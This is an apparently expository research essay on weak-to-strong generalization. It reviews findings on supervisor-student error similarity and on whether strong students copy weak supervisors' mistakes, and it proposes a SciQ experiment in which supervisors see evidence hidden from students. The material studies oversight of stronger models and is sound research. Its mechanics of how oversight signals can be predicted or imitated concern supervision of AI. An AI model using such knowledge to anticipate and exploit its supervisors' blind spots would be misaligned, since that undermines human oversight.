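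Li and Cai prove that, for their own pair of indistinguishable cases, no method that lacks access to true labels is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether the student gains.

A few true labels help a great deal. Replacing y with y − s in the second average reduces the noise without changing the average. If teacher-labelled data have already allowed the first average to be estimated precisely, then with the careful doctor, 25 cases with true labels would be enough to estimate the gain of −0.75 with a standard error of 0.3.

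Weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for a situation where no human can judge the answers reliably, and true labels may be hard to find in that situation. EleutherAI concludes that even a model that happens to generalize well needs checking against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study had such a check, because each submission returned a score based on the ground truth.

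### Supervisors that make different mistakes

If a student filters out mistakes that it would not make itself, it should gain more from a supervisor unlike it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. They measured similarity as how often two models give the same answer, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. This measure is 0 when the models' mistakes are independent and positive when the models tend to make the same mistakes. They measured similarity before training, whereas the misfit that Charikar and colleagues studied compares the labels with a student already trained on them.

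The student's improvement had a correlation of −0.85 with its similarity to the supervisor, so it improved most when they differed most. Controlling for the gap in accuracy between them weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues say they have not shown causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

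On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, below their supervisors' 79.2%, and reached 82.5% after training. The ceiling was 86.3%. Goel and colleagues then looked separately at the questions on which the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed:

- Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. It must have drawn on what it already knew.
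- Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student.

Some of the second figure may be due to chance, because these tasks have two possible answers and two copies of a model trained differently will disagree on some questions anyway.

Giving a supervisor hidden evidence should make its mistakes less like the student's, but it may also make the supervisor right for reasons the student cannot see. Both effects make the supervisor and student less similar, but only the first helps the student. The correlation comes from supervisors that saw the same input as their students, so we can't use it to predict how much a withheld passage would help.

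Evidence hidden from the student might still become more useful as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, choosing a different model as supervisor will be a less effective way to make its mistakes differ from the student's. Giving the supervisor different evidence could be an alternative.

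### Will a strong student learn to mimic its supervisor?

A common objection to weak-to-strong training is that a strong enough student with enough data will learn to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, because training rewards it for matching them. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, simple training on the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

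Their experiments show the beginning of this. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar limit in theory. A pretrained student improves at first, then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

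Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas there was no particular reason for the students in these experiments to be good at predicting a small language model's mistakes.

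The objection is right if x determines the supervisor's label, but hidden evidence breaks that assumption. If the label also depends on a randomly chosen passage, no student, however capable, can predict it from the question. More data then only brings the student closer to the average label.

But the objection still holds where x contains traces of the hidden evidence. For example, a question about a fashionable diet may well have come with a passage from a website that sells it. A stronger student is better at guessing such evidence from the question, so a large model may infer what a small one cannot. If each question always comes with the same passage, the passage is a function of the question, and a strong enough student could learn how the supervisor responds to it. Only evidence that is independent of x remains hidden however strong the student becomes.

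It also holds where the student memorizes labels, because it will then repeat even random mistakes when the same questions come up in use.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

There seems to be no published experiment in which a weak language model labels data with access to extra evidence and a stronger one is trained on those labels without seeing that evidence, although a brief search could easily miss one.

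The closest design is in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024). Two auxiliary models argue for opposite sides over several rounds, and a weak model reads their final arguments before deciding whether an answer is correct. The training set includes the question, the answer and the decision, but not the arguments. But the auxiliary models see only the question and the answer, so a strong student could in principle predict their arguments and when those would mislead the weak model. The same problem affects one of the methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand, in which the strong student learns to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge.

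SciQ would be a convenient place to start, because its questions come with supporting passages and EleutherAI has already used versions with and without them. The experimenters could replace some of the passages with misleading ones, chosen at random, and keep a record of which questions received them. At least four conditions would be necessary:

| Supervisor sees | Student sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
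| Question only | Question only | The ordinary weak-to-strong result |
| Question and passage | Question only | The withholding proposal |
| Question and passage | Question and passage | Whether a student that sees the cause copies more of the mistakes |
| Question and an unrelated passage | Question only | Whether any extra text has the same effect |

The second and third conditions should use the same labels, so that they differ only in what the student sees. The experimenters should count how often each student makes the supervisor's mistake on new questions where a misleading passage has fooled the supervisor. Overall accuracy would not be a fair comparison, because a student who sees the passages can also learn from the sound ones.

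The first two conditions need a different control. A supervisor with passages will probably be more accurate, which could improve the student even if withholding the passages has no benefit of its own. A better control would be to adjust the share of misleading passages until the two supervisors make equally many mistakes. Adding random flips until the labels are equally accurate would not solve the problem, since random flips are the easiest errors to filter out.

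The supervisor should also label some questions several times, with different passages each time. This would show how much its labels vary for a fixed x, and comparing them with the true answers would show how much of that variation is error. A separate strong model could try to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new questions from x alone. If it did better than it could from the overall error rate alone, some of the mistakes would be simulatable without the passages.

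The large model may already be able to answer most SciQ questions, in which case almost any labels would be enough to bring out the right answers. The experimenters should record its accuracy before training and include questions it cannot yet answer. They should use true labels only for the final test, not to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep.

Researchers should also vary the size of the student and the amount of data, and limit how often the student trains on the same examples. If the passages are hidden from the student, a student of any size should copy fewer of the mistakes the passages cause as the number of questions grows. If larger students copy more of these mistakes, the questions probably reveal information about the passages.
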